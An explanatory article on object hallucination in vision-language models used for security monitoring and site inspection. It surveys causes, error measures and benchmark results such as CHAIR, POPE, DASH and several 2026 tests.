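# Consequences of object hallucination in vision-language systems used for security and monitoring

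## Vision-language models in monitoring, and how they report things that are not there

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. An operator can give it a frame from a loading-dock camera and ask whether anyone is there, or ask for a description of the scene. Companies that make cameras, robots and video software now sell these models for security and monitoring. Much of this work is watching places where very little happens, and Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, points out in an essay on the technology that nobody wants to pay people to do that around the clock.

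Vision-language models sometimes report an object that is not in the image, whether they invent it or mistake something else for it. Researchers call this object hallucination. The error matters more on a security feed than on a holiday photo, because it may send a guard to a door or alert the police. The best-documented harms so far, including searches and lockdowns at schools after gun-detection alerts, come from systems that nobody has shown to be vision-language models, so it is important to know how these models differ from earlier object detectors.

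### From an image to a sentence

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides vision-language models into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two.

The encoder typically cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels each, and turns each square into a list of numbers. A neural network then adjusts each list using the others, so that the numbers for a patch of coat carry some information about the person wearing it. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The connector, often a small network, converts the encoder's output into the same form, so the language model receives the picture as additional tokens. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), which documents one recent model, describes a single stream of image and text tokens.

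The language model then writes. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. With *v* for the image tokens, *x* for the user's prompt and *y* for the reply, the probability of a whole reply is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

Each new token depends on the picture, the prompt and everything the model has already written. The picture makes some words more probable than others, which is usually enough to produce an accurate description, but no step checks a word such as "ladder" against the picture before the model outputs it.

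### Why the text can name an absent object

The prompt and the half-written reply also make some words more probable, and they can outweigh the picture. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research, a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. The model wrote "seven", as it did without the picture. They then compared the model's token probabilities with and without the image on a set of questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The image changed the probabilities less when the model hallucinated (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.46, where 0 means identical) than when it answered correctly (1.20).

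Ren and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from the language side, and they offer another test as evidence that the encoder is not at fault. On the questions where LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated, they used its encoder alone to measure how well the picture matched the phrase "A photo of a [object]". This gave the right answer 83% of the time.

That result is weaker than it looks. The encoder test was right 83.7% of the time when it answered "present", and it detected 98.3% of the objects that were there. These figures imply that about 82% of the pictures contained the object. Most of these "hallucinations" were therefore objects that LLaVA had overlooked, and always answering "present" would have scored almost as well as the encoder. On the remaining pictures, where LLaVA had reported an object that was absent, the encoder test was right only about one time in seven. The experiment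 is therefore weak evidence that the encoder is not at fault for object hallucination in the narrow sense of reporting absent objects.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Priors* that the visual side is a source of hallucination. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, while altering the output of its vision encoder. Added noise, lower resolution and a weaker encoder cut average accuracy from 0.842 to between 0.739 and 0.822, and a stronger encoder raised it to 0.864. Accuracy counts both overlooked and invented objects as errors, so the results don't isolate hallucination, but they do show that better vision reduces errors overall.

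Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, distinguish between the two errors. They attribute reports of absent objects to associations the model learns in training between one object's appearance and another's name. Toilets and sinks, for example, often appear together in training images. When asked whether there was a sink in a photograph that showed only a toilet, their model treated part of the toilet as evidence of a sink and answered yes.

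In longer descriptions, the model's own earlier words also contribute to hallucination. *PAS* (2025) links invented objects to over-reliance on the preceding text, and *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found in captions of 5,000 everyday photographs that invented objects tend to come later than real ones. *HaloProbe* also found that the model gave the image less weight when it invented an object, but only on average. At the same position in a caption, the model often gave the image as much weight for invented objects as for real ones, or more, so software cannot reliably flag invented objects by low image weight alone.

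Xu and colleagues suggest that long descriptions depend more on language and short yes/no answers more on visual features, which seems the most sensible way to reconcile these findings. Monitoring systems use both kinds of output. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar internal pathway behind the errors in five models, so the fault is not limited to one design. Suppressing that pathway cut object hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

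### Object detectors and their scores

An object detector marks objects in an image with boxes and scores but writes no prose. *WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding waste on conveyors, streets and rivers, compared detectors with vision-language models on the same pictures. A classic detector can report only the types of object it was trained on, such as the 80 everyday categories in COCO, a common training set. A newer type, the open-vocabulary detector, lets users name the objects in text when they run it, but it still returns boxes with scores.

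The score lets the operator trade false reports against missed detections. NVIDIA's *Alert Verification* describes a camera-alert design in which the detector looks by default for "person" with a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold would reduce false reports but miss more people. Vision-language models can write box coordinates into their replies, but Bekhouche and colleagues got no scores with them, so they had to leave these models out of their main accuracy measure, which requires ranking boxes by score.

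A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right, at least for small models. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models of about two billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about 100 food photographs, which were degraded in various ways. One of the models, Qwen2-VL, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition, and these ratings were typically no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens separated them well. In severe darkness, however, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, roughly what guessing among four options would give, while neither the stated confidence nor the token probabilities changed much.

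Artificially darkened food photographs are very different from images of a car park at night, and the result may not apply to large models. However, cameras run small models. In Security Sales & Integration's *How Vision System AIs Are Shifting from Classification to Understanding* (2026), Jerome Gigot of the chip maker Ambarella puts the usual limit for on-camera processing at about four billion parameters.

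Buyers give up the dial in exchange for a system that can recognize a wider range of things. Stanley gives the example of a zebra, which a vision-language model might find in a video even if it was never trained on a picture of one, because its text training covers striped horses. A detector trained only on people and vehicles will never report a zebra, even by mistake, but a vision-language model's false reports are not limited to a fixed list of objects.

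### Kinds of visual error

Object hallucination covers two faults, invention and misidentification. In an invention, the model reports an object that corresponds to nothing in the image. Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, had annotators check model captions for news photographs, and one caption placed a person outside a building in a scene that had no building. In a misidentification, the model gives the wrong name to something that is there, as when it reports a reflection in a shop window as a person. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, found that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, could identify a whisk beside a knife when the question mentioned a whisk. When it had to name several objects at once, it instead reported a fork, an object often found with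 knives.

The line between the two is not sharp. The sink that Si and colleagues describe is not in the photograph, but a real toilet prompted the model to report it. Researchers also draw the line in different places. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies calling a cat a dog as a wrong attribute, separate from reporting an object that does not exist, while Xu and colleagues and Si and colleagues count overlooked objects as hallucinations. Two papers that report a rate of "object hallucination" may therefore have counted different things.

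Other errors concern objects that are in the picture. The model may get an attribute wrong, such as calling a blue dress red, or an action wrong, as in a caption collected by Rawte and colleagues that described a skateboarder as a surfer. Classifications vary here too. *OmniHallu* (2026) groups fabricated actions with errors about events, whereas *HalLoc* (2025) treats what a single person is doing as an attribute of that person. In security work, the kinds of error can also overlap. If a model reports that a man is pointing a gun when he is holding up a phone, it is wrong about both the object and the action.

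Identity errors, in which a model gives the wrong name to a person who is in the image, are another kind of error. Kosmos-2, one of the models that Rawte and colleagues tested, named Sam Altman of OpenAI as Sean Parker on one run and as Sergey Brin on the next. Face-recognition systems, which compare a face with stored faces, also make identity errors, and the wrongful arrests that result are a separate subject from object hallucination.

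### The jobs that companies give these models

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes software templates for video monitoring that other firms can adapt, and its announcement of a recent version covers most of the field. The templates show what NVIDIA offers, not what any particular site runs.

In captioning, the model summarizes a recording and time-stamps its events. NVIDIA's template handles hour-long recordings. Home-camera products do the same for short clips.

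Some vision-language models answer a standing question about a video feed. The user types a request once, and the model checks the video against it at regular intervals. Gigot describes working demonstrations at the 2026 ISC West trade show, including a request for an alert whenever someone lingers by a jewelry case for more than 90 seconds. Some of these ran entirely on the camera. Gigot also writes that such systems send far fewer nuisance alerts than older ones, but gives no figures, and Ambarella sells chips for such systems.

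*Confirming or rejecting a detector's alarm.* In NVIDIA's design, a detector watches the stream, and rule-based software turns its detections into candidate alerts, such as a person in a restricted area. The vision-language model then receives a short clip of each candidate and answers yes or no. NVIDIA's *VSS Event Reviewer* describes the same idea with a set of yes/no questions for each clip. This takes less computing power than having the model watch continuously, and its stated purpose is to reduce false positives. If the model hallucinates the object that the detector wrongly reported, the false alert goes through as verified.

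To search archived footage, an investigator types a description and the software returns matching clips. NVIDIA's template accepts actions, events and attributes as search terms. If the model hallucinates a match, the software shows the investigator the wrong clip.

A platform can have the model screen each uploaded picture against its rules, such as a ban on weapons. The model works on a single image, often without a surrounding scene to compare it with.

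*Inspecting goods and sites* is the job with the clearest evidence of use by paying customers. Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a four-legged robot that walks through factories and takes photographs at set points. Its Orbit software then asks a model questions about the photographs. In the product webinar *Beyond the Routine*, two Boston Dynamics managers list questions such as whether a door is open, whether the fire extinguishers are in place and how many pallets stand in an area, and say that some customers already use the feature. In April 2026 the company added Google's Gemini models to the feature, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Boston Dynamics integrates Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model into Spot inspection platform* (2026).

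If the model reports a fire extinguisher on an empty hook, this object hallucination raises no alarm, the inspection passes, and nobody goes to check.

### Four measures of error

Most of the evidence on these systems is one of four numbers. Suppose a site checks 1,000 images for people, and 20 of them contain a person. The counts below are made up for illustration.

| | Person in the image | No person | Total |
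|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a person | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| System reports no person | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of images that contain the object, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. *Recall* is the share of those images in which the system reports the object, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of images without the object in which the system reports it anyway, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of the system's positive reports that are correct, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

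The last two numbers are easy to confuse. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 5% false-positive rate and 94.9% accuracy for this system, even though a guard who answers its alerts would find nobody there nearly three times out of four. So many alerts are false because the base rate is low, with empty images outnumbering images of people by 49 to 1.

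## Benchmark tests with absent objects

Benchmarks for vision-language models mostly report scores such as accuracy, an average of precision and recall, or the share of captions that contain a mistake, rather than a false-positive rate. Most of these tests build on two protocols, from 2018 and 2023, and many still use the same pictures and list of objects.

### Counting the objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Software picks out every word in a caption that names one of the 80 COCO object types, with the help of a synonym list that maps "player" to "person", for example. It then checks each object against a list of what the picture contains, which combines annotators' object labels with captions that people wrote for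 the same picture. CHAIR has two versions, one per object and one per caption:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One captioning model described a woman with a cell phone as sitting on a bench, although the image contained no bench. One of the three objects it named was absent, so the caption's CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33 and its CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1. The captioning models of 2018 named an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions on the standard COCO test set.

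CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is one minus precision, calculated over the objects a model mentions. It isn't a false-positive rate, because it ignores the absent objects that the model correctly left out. A model can also improve its score by writing less. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA, the forerunner of LLaVA-1.5, for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The second prompt produced captions about 40% longer, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP, which wrote about eight words for either prompt, stayed below 4%.

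A caption can mention an object without claiming that it is present. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected 25,497 object mentions from the captions of five open models and separated those that assert an object's presence from those that don't. "A bench for people to sit on", for example, mentions people without saying that any are in the picture. Other non-assertive mentions include a painting of a ship, "possibly a remote control" and "no cars are visible". CHAIR counted about half of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. An alert system that scans captions for the word "people" would make a similar mistake with "no people are visible".

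This mattered little for older models. Only 1.3% of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions on random COCO pictures were non-assertive, while 28.2% of the objects it asserted were absent. The two are nearly as common as each other in the four newer models, from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision-2 families, where hallucinations fell to between 5.7% and 8.9% of asserted objects and non-assertive mentions rose to between 4.2% and 5.0% of all mentions.

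Those hallucination rates may be somewhat too high. Hsu and colleagues checked whether objects were present using only the COCO object labels. Rohrbach and colleagues had found that leaving out human captions inflates the count, because the labels miss things that people mention. Of the newer models' mentions that Hsu and colleagues labelled as hallucinated, 26% to 36% counted as correct under CHAIR, so some of those objects may really be in the pictures.

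### Asking about objects directly

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a replacement for CHAIR. It consists of short questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs. Each photograph has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so half the correct answers are "yes".

POPE has three versions, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version draws them from all the object types missing from the photograph. The popular version uses the missing types most common in the whole dataset. The adversarial version uses the missing types that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, such as a keyboard for a photograph with a mouse and a laptop.

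The popular and adversarial versions reflect the objects that models tended to hallucinate. When Li and colleagues counted hallucinated objects in captions, roughly half were among the ten most common COCO types. In pictures with a dining table, more than half were among the ten types that most often appear with one.

Three of the five models tested in the POPE paper answered "yes" to nearly every question. One of them, MultiModal-GPT, did so on every question in the popular and adversarial versions, which gave it an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of 66.7%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is POPE's main score, and it can look respectable even for a model that would report a person in every empty room.

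Some models' tendency to answer "yes" to nearly every question also undermines the argument that POPE is stable across wordings. Li and colleagues drew that conclusion after putting POPE's questions to LLaVA in four wordings and finding that F1 barely changed (it averaged 67.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). But LLaVA nearly always said "yes", and any model that does so scores close to 66.7% however the question is phrased. Wording does change the answers of some other models.

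### Recovering the false-positive rate

Published precision and recall are enough to work out the false-positive rate if the test is balanced. Suppose it has *n* questions about present objects and *n* about absent ones, and call recall *R* and precision *P*. The model makes *Rn* correct positive reports, and a precision of *P* means that there are *Rn*(1 − *P*)/*P* false ones. Dividing by the *n* absent-object questions gives

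$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

On a balanced test, a model with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85 has a false-positive rate of 0.85 × 0.10 / 0.90, or about 9.4%. On an unbalanced test, the rate is this result multiplied by the ratio of present-object to absent-object questions.

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) gives raw counts for 17 open models, which can be used to check the formula. On the adversarial version, InternVL2.5-8B had a precision of 80.0% and a recall of 92.1%, which converts to a false-report rate of 23.0%. The counts show 346 false reports in 1,500 questions, or 23.1%.

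The table gives rates for five models on POPE's original labels. The InstructBLIP rates are converted from the scores Li and colleagues published, and the others come from the raw counts.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate, random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (2023) | 93–94% | 16.5% | 31.2% | 44.6% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 95.9% | 7.1% | 21.3% | 33.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 92.1% | 3.2% | 14.5% | 23.1% |
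| Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 79.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.3% |

The choice of absent objects changes the false-positive rate by a factor of two to seven for the same model on the same photographs. A POPE false-positive rate therefore means little without the version of the test.

Models that find more of the real objects also report more absent ones, and F1 penalizes these false positives only lightly. Averaged over the three versions, InternVL2.5-26B had the best F1 of the 17 models, at 90.1%, with a false-positive rate of 14.4%. PaliGemma2-3B came fourteenth, at 87.4%, but its false-positive rate was only 2.7%. An operator who pays for every false call-out might well prefer PaliGemma2-3B, if it is acceptable that the model misses a fifth of the objects.

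### Wrong answers in the answer key

POPE takes its answer key from the COCO labels, some of which are wrong. Two people working for Neuhaus and Hein rechecked all 500 photographs and agreed on new labels. Among the questions marked "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% were ambiguous. Annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, for instance, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Among the questions marked "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

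Some of the incorrect "no" labels were on images with people in the background or behind glass whom the original annotators had missed. A model that detected such a person would have lost marks for hallucinating, although a security system is supposed to detect them.

Correcting the labels nearly doubled the number of false positives for most models on the random version. InternVL2.5-26B went from 60 to 111, or from 4.0% to 6.9% of the absent-object questions. Under the original labels, it was marked correct for agreeing that the scooter was a motorcycle. On the adversarial version, the number of false positives fell slightly because some objects labeled absent were actually in the images. InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth on average F1.

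As models improve, label errors make up a growing share of their remaining mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), which describes a system that decides when a model should look more closely at part of a picture, reports 234 answers marked wrong on POPE among those the system accepted after a single view. With the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were still wrong. Questions answered after a single view were probably easier than average, but POPE clearly has little room left to separate good models.

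### Searching for pictures that fool a model

A low score on 500 photographs might only mean that the photographs are easy. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for harder ones in ReLAION-5B, a vast collection of web images.

For each object, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. The researchers used these as search queries, and also tried a more elaborate method. They took an image generator and adjusted its input *C* until the generated picture *q*(*C*) led the vision-language model to answer "yes" to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" while an open-vocabulary detector found no leopard. In mathematical terms, they minimized

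$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{“Yes”} \mid q(C), \text{question}) \; - \; \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\bigr)$$

The first term falls as the model grows more certain of "yes", and the second stops the generator from simply drawing a leopard.

The researchers then used the generated pictures to search for real ones. For each real image that triggered the error, they retrieved 50 similar images, removed near-duplicates and checked whether the error recurred. They grouped the images that caused the error into clusters. Across three target models and 380 object classes, they found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images.

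Some clusters make sense. PaliGemma, one of the three models, reported ptarmigans on bare mountainsides, which is where ptarmigans live. Others are much harder to anticipate, such as pictures of beads in which it reported a leopard. (Beads with a leopard pattern do exist, though these were not among them.)

A detector labeled the objects as absent, so some of the "hallucinations" could be correct answers. Human checkers reviewed ten images for each of the 380 objects, found the object in 5.2% of the images, and could not decide on 7.8%. The automatic labels were still better than POPE's. When the checkers reviewed 137 apparent false positives by PaliGemma on POPE, they found the object in 25.5% of them, and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

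When an image fooled one model, Llama 3.2-VL made the same mistake 11% of the time on average, the two Qwen2-VL models 18% and 19%, and the other models between 31% and 60%. The size of the language model hardly mattered, since the Qwen2-VL models with 7 and 72 billion parameters were almost equally vulnerable. The vision encoder mattered more. Of two models that differed only in their encoder, one had a rate of 60% and the other 43%. The model with the lower rate also had lower recall on real objects, 77% compared with 83%, so some of the improvement may be a general reluctance to say "yes".

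Based on these figures, a site that switches models would get rid of most of the old model's recurring errors. The new model will have recurring errors of its own, and a test set built from the old model's mistakes would not reveal them.

Augustin and colleagues also made a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from 1,341 images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL had reported an object that two people confirmed was absent. PaliGemma2-3B had a false-positive rate of 59.1% on these images, against 2.7% on POPE. For Ovis2-8B the rates were 55.2% and 5.1%. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, had the lowest rate on DASH-B, at 23.3%. The images were selected because they had caused errors, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary use, but they show that a model with a very low false-positive rate on POPE can still make frequent errors on other real photographs.

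### The tests of 2026

Several newer benchmarks are designed to show why a model fails as well as how often. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 124 generated scenes, each with one object that looks out of place and one expected object erased. It separately varies how strongly statements in the prompt push the model towards the wrong answer and how closely the image is cropped around the out-of-place object. Cropping helped most models detect objects they had missed. Larger models were generally more accurate, but they were not always less affected by misleading statements. On a scale where 100 means no errors in response to such statements, InternVL2.5 scored 65.7 with 8 billion parameters and 58.9 with 38 billion.

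*DO-Bench* also includes three commercial models that were recent in April 2026. Their false-positive rates, calculated from the published scores, are about 4% for GPT-5.2, 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19% for Gemini 3 Flash. The calculation assumes twice as many questions about present objects as about absent ones, as the scores imply. Gemini still had the highest accuracy of the three, 88.5%, because it found 92.5% of the present objects, while GPT-5.2 found 80.5%. Three-quarters of the questions about erased objects came with a misleading statement, and the false-positive rates are probably lower for questions without one.

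*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) uses 258 COCO photographs and asks plain questions about absent objects that closely resemble one in the picture, such as a magazine when the picture shows a newspaper. The ten models tested included Qwen3.5-Plus, Seed-2.0, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout. All of them recognized at least 93% of the objects that were present, but they also said "yes" to between 16% and 37% of the lookalikes. Qwen3.5-Plus was wrong on 20%, or 22% when it reasoned before answering. With 258 photographs, both figures are uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The questions are deliberately harder than average, because an AI model picked the most confusable pair it could find in each photograph.

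Monitoring software often passes a model several frames at once, which may increase hallucination. In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (MIOH), Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on 3,484 questions about sets of pictures. On questions about whether an object is present, average accuracy was 62.4% for easy sets and 51.9% when the scene suggested an object that was missing. With eight pictures, it dropped to 30.0%. GPT-5 scored 88.6% on the misleading scenes and 55.3% with more pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.5% and 56.4%.

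These numbers don't convert into false-positive rates, because many of the questions take other forms, such as which of several pictures contains a zebra. A further experiment, by Min and colleagues, is easier to apply. They asked models whether an object appeared anywhere in a set of pictures, then asked about each picture separately and combined the answers. Every model in the comparison did better with separate questions. However, the pictures were unrelated photographs, and successive frames from one camera might not cause the same errors. *LIVE* (2026), a benchmark from November, always shows four pictures and varies how many of them the question concerns.

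*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent commercial models. The researchers removed one essential part from the object in a photograph, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle, and asked whether that part was visible. They used 452 pairs of edited and original pictures and queried nine models on October 3 and 4, 2026. They also counted a reply that the part was "visible but hard to see" as a false report.

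| Model | Removed part reported as visible | Correct on the original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.9% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 39.6% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45.8% | 98.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.1% | 99.8% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 53.8% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.9% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.3% | 99.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 60.4% | 96.2% |
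| Three human annotators | 2.4% | 100.0% |

All nine models missed the same 73 absences. The human score is slightly inflated because the researchers re-edited any picture that at least two of the three annotators got wrong, but that cannot explain a gap this large.

Bicycles without handlebars are rare, and the test deliberately uses pictures that differ from what a model would predict. It also concerns parts of objects, which models may handle worse than whole ones. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often these models would report a person in an empty corridor. The test is much closer to the real task in inspection, where the question is often whether something that should be there is missing.

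Object detectors did no better. Luo and colleagues gave three open-vocabulary detectors the name of the part and compared their scores for edited and original pictures. When one picture of each type was drawn at random, the best detector scored the original higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Luo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The classifier separated edited from original pictures better than the model's own answers did (0.89 to 0.94 on the same scale, against 0.82). This is consistent with the view that the language model receives the visual information but doesn't use it. They acknowledge, however, that the classifier may instead have picked up traces of the editing.

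### Benchmark photographs and camera feeds

Nearly all these results come from clear, daylight photographs of everyday life, and a large share come from COCO. Developers have used COCO pictures heavily in training, so these images are familiar to the models. COCO's 80 object types include people, cars and knives, but not guns, ladders or fire extinguishers. DASH covers many more objects, but its pictures also come from the web rather than from surveillance cameras. Hallucination rates on surveillance footage therefore need to be measured separately.

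Each photograph in POPE contains at least three labelled objects, so the benchmark has no pictures of an empty yard, which is what many security cameras film for most of the night. Models fail most often on absent objects that the rest of the scene suggests. An empty yard may suggest fewer objects, in which case POPE would overstate how often models hallucinate on such footage. But shadows and reflections might also suggest objects, so POPE's results can't establish whether models would hallucinate less often on an empty yard.

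New tests still divide evenly between "yes" and "no" answers. *Before the Token Commits* (September 2026) introduces a benchmark with 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements for each task. An even split is sensible for comparing models, but precision depends on how often the object is present. The false-positive rate is therefore the benchmark result to use for a particular site, as long as the test pictures without the object resemble those at the site.

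The benchmarks are too coarse to measure very low error rates. Because 1.7% of POPE's "no" labels are wrong, the original test cannot distinguish a model that errs on 1% of absent objects from one that errs on 0.1%. For a camera that checks a scene thousands of times a day, those rates would mean 10 false detections or 1 for every 1,000 checks for an absent object.

An average over hundreds of photographs also does not show how errors cluster. A fixed camera films the same wall, tree and parked trailer every day. If that view resembles one of the clusters that Augustin and colleagues found, the model may repeatedly report the same absent object, while an identical model on the next camera does not.

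## What makes a model report absent objects more or less often

An operator has little control over what a camera films, but chooses the question sent to the model with each frame, the length of the answer and the model's settings. Researchers have tried to vary each of these separately, along with the scene itself. Most of the experiments use open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and everyday or generated pictures, so the direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over to a monitoring system.

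### Scenes that suggest the object

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models report an absent object more often when the rest of the picture makes it likely. It chooses the absent object for each photograph, whereas POPE's adversarial version relies on counts across the whole dataset. Software finds the most similar-looking photograph, then ranks the absent objects by how well their names match that second photograph. Shown a baseball field, GPT-4o correctly said there was no car but reported a ball that wasn't there.

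ORIC also tests models on objects that are present but unexpected, such as a train in an office scene. To find them, the researchers gave GPT-4o a list of the main objects in each photograph and asked whether it would expect the other objects in it. They compared both kinds of question with questions about randomly chosen objects. The table converts the paper's recall figures into error rates.

| Model | Absent objects reported: random | Absent objects reported: expected in the scene | Present objects missed: random | Present objects missed: out of place |
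|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 28.4% | 14.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3-9B | 2.2% | 18.3% | 19.1% | 31.2% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 11.3% | 32.6% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| Emu3 | 2.7% | 18.8% | 32.8% | 51.3% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (a detector) | 14.5% | 47.0% | 4.5% | 8.4% |

False reports roughly doubled for GPT-4o and rose about eightfold for InternVL3-9B. Labeling errors explain little of this increase, since a manual check of 300 ORIC questions found only six errors.

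Missed objects matter just as much for security work, because guards usually want to know about things that are out of place. Context makes a model more likely to report an expected object that is absent, such as a fire extinguisher missing from the wall, and less likely to report an unexpected object that is present.

Grounding DINO writes no text, yet its false reports rose the most in percentage points, so language models completing familiar phrases can't fully explain the increase. The result fits the account by Si and colleagues, in which training links one object's appearance to another's name. However, the researchers set the detector's threshold at 0.25, half the default in NVIDIA's design, which probably added to its false reports.

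### Questions that take the object for granted

Unlike "Is there a person?", the question "Where is the person?" assumes that a person is present. *HALLUCINOGEN* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2025) measured the difference this makes on 3,000 pairs of a COCO photograph and an object. Models were asked to locate the object, describe its surroundings, or say what would change if someone removed it, with five wordings for each task. The table gives accuracy on these tasks and on direct questions.

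| Question | LLaVA-1.5 | mPLUG-OWL2 | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it there? | 74.5% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 84.6% |
| Where is it? | 82.2% | 65.5% | 81.3% | 77.6% |
| What surrounds it? | 59.5% | 57.3% | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| What if we removed it? | 47.3% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 55.6% |

"Where" questions lowered the scores of three of the models by 6 to 23 points, but LLaVA-1.5 scored higher on them than on the direct question. The questions about surroundings and removal lowered every model's score.

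Overlooked objects also lower accuracy, so these figures are not false-positive rates. In Seth and colleagues' breakdown of Qwen2-VL's errors, false reports of an object made up 72% of the errors on location questions and 96% on removal questions. That works out to about 14% of all location questions and 47% of all removal questions.

In some of those replies, the model may only be going along with the question's premise. The main scoring method counts a reply as asserting the object unless it contains a word such as "no" or "not", so it can count a reply that only discusses what a street would look like without the car. Security monitoring rarely involves such hypothetical questions, so the location and surroundings rows matter more here.

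The most telling test used pictures of random noise, which contain no objects and no scene to suggest one. LLaVA-1.5 correctly said the object was absent in 69% of its replies to questions about location, but in only 15% for questions about surroundings and 10% for questions about removal. The figures for mPLUG-OWL2 were 72%, 16% and 12%. Because nothing in the pictures could mislead the models, the wording of the questions must have caused most of these errors.

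### Insistent prompts

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, tested whether pressure in the prompt has a similar effect. They generated a set of 600 pictures, Ghost-100, in which the requested detail is missing or unreadable, such as a badge with a blurred name or a clock that shows no valid time. They gave three open models five prompts for each picture, ranging from a mild question to a command that forbade refusal, and human annotators judged the replies.

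All three models invented far more answers at the second level than at the first. The rate then dipped at the third level for Qwen3-VL, the fourth for Qwen2-VL and the fifth for MiniCPM-V. Hong and colleagues suggest that the harsher language triggered refusals learned in safety training.

The first jump reflects a change in the question as well as the tone. The mildest prompt asks whether the name is clearly visible, yes or no, while the others ask for a transcription, which presupposes that there is something to transcribe. A refusal also doesn't show that the model used the picture correctly. In one published example, the model responded to the harshest prompt by withholding the name on a badge for privacy reasons, although it had read the name as "NATURAL" in response to an earlier prompt.

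The follow-up study is larger. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, extended Ghost-100 to 800 pictures and tested nine open models. Between the mildest and the harshest prompt, the share of invented answers rose from 23% to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 21% to 38% for Qwen3-VL and from 39% to 64% for DeepSeek-VL. InternVL2.5 stayed at about 14% throughout. Gemma 4 E4B went from 1.5% to 13.5% at the middle level and then almost to zero. (The exact rates deserve some caution, because the paper gives InternVL2.5 an average of 3.4% in one place and 14.4% in another.)

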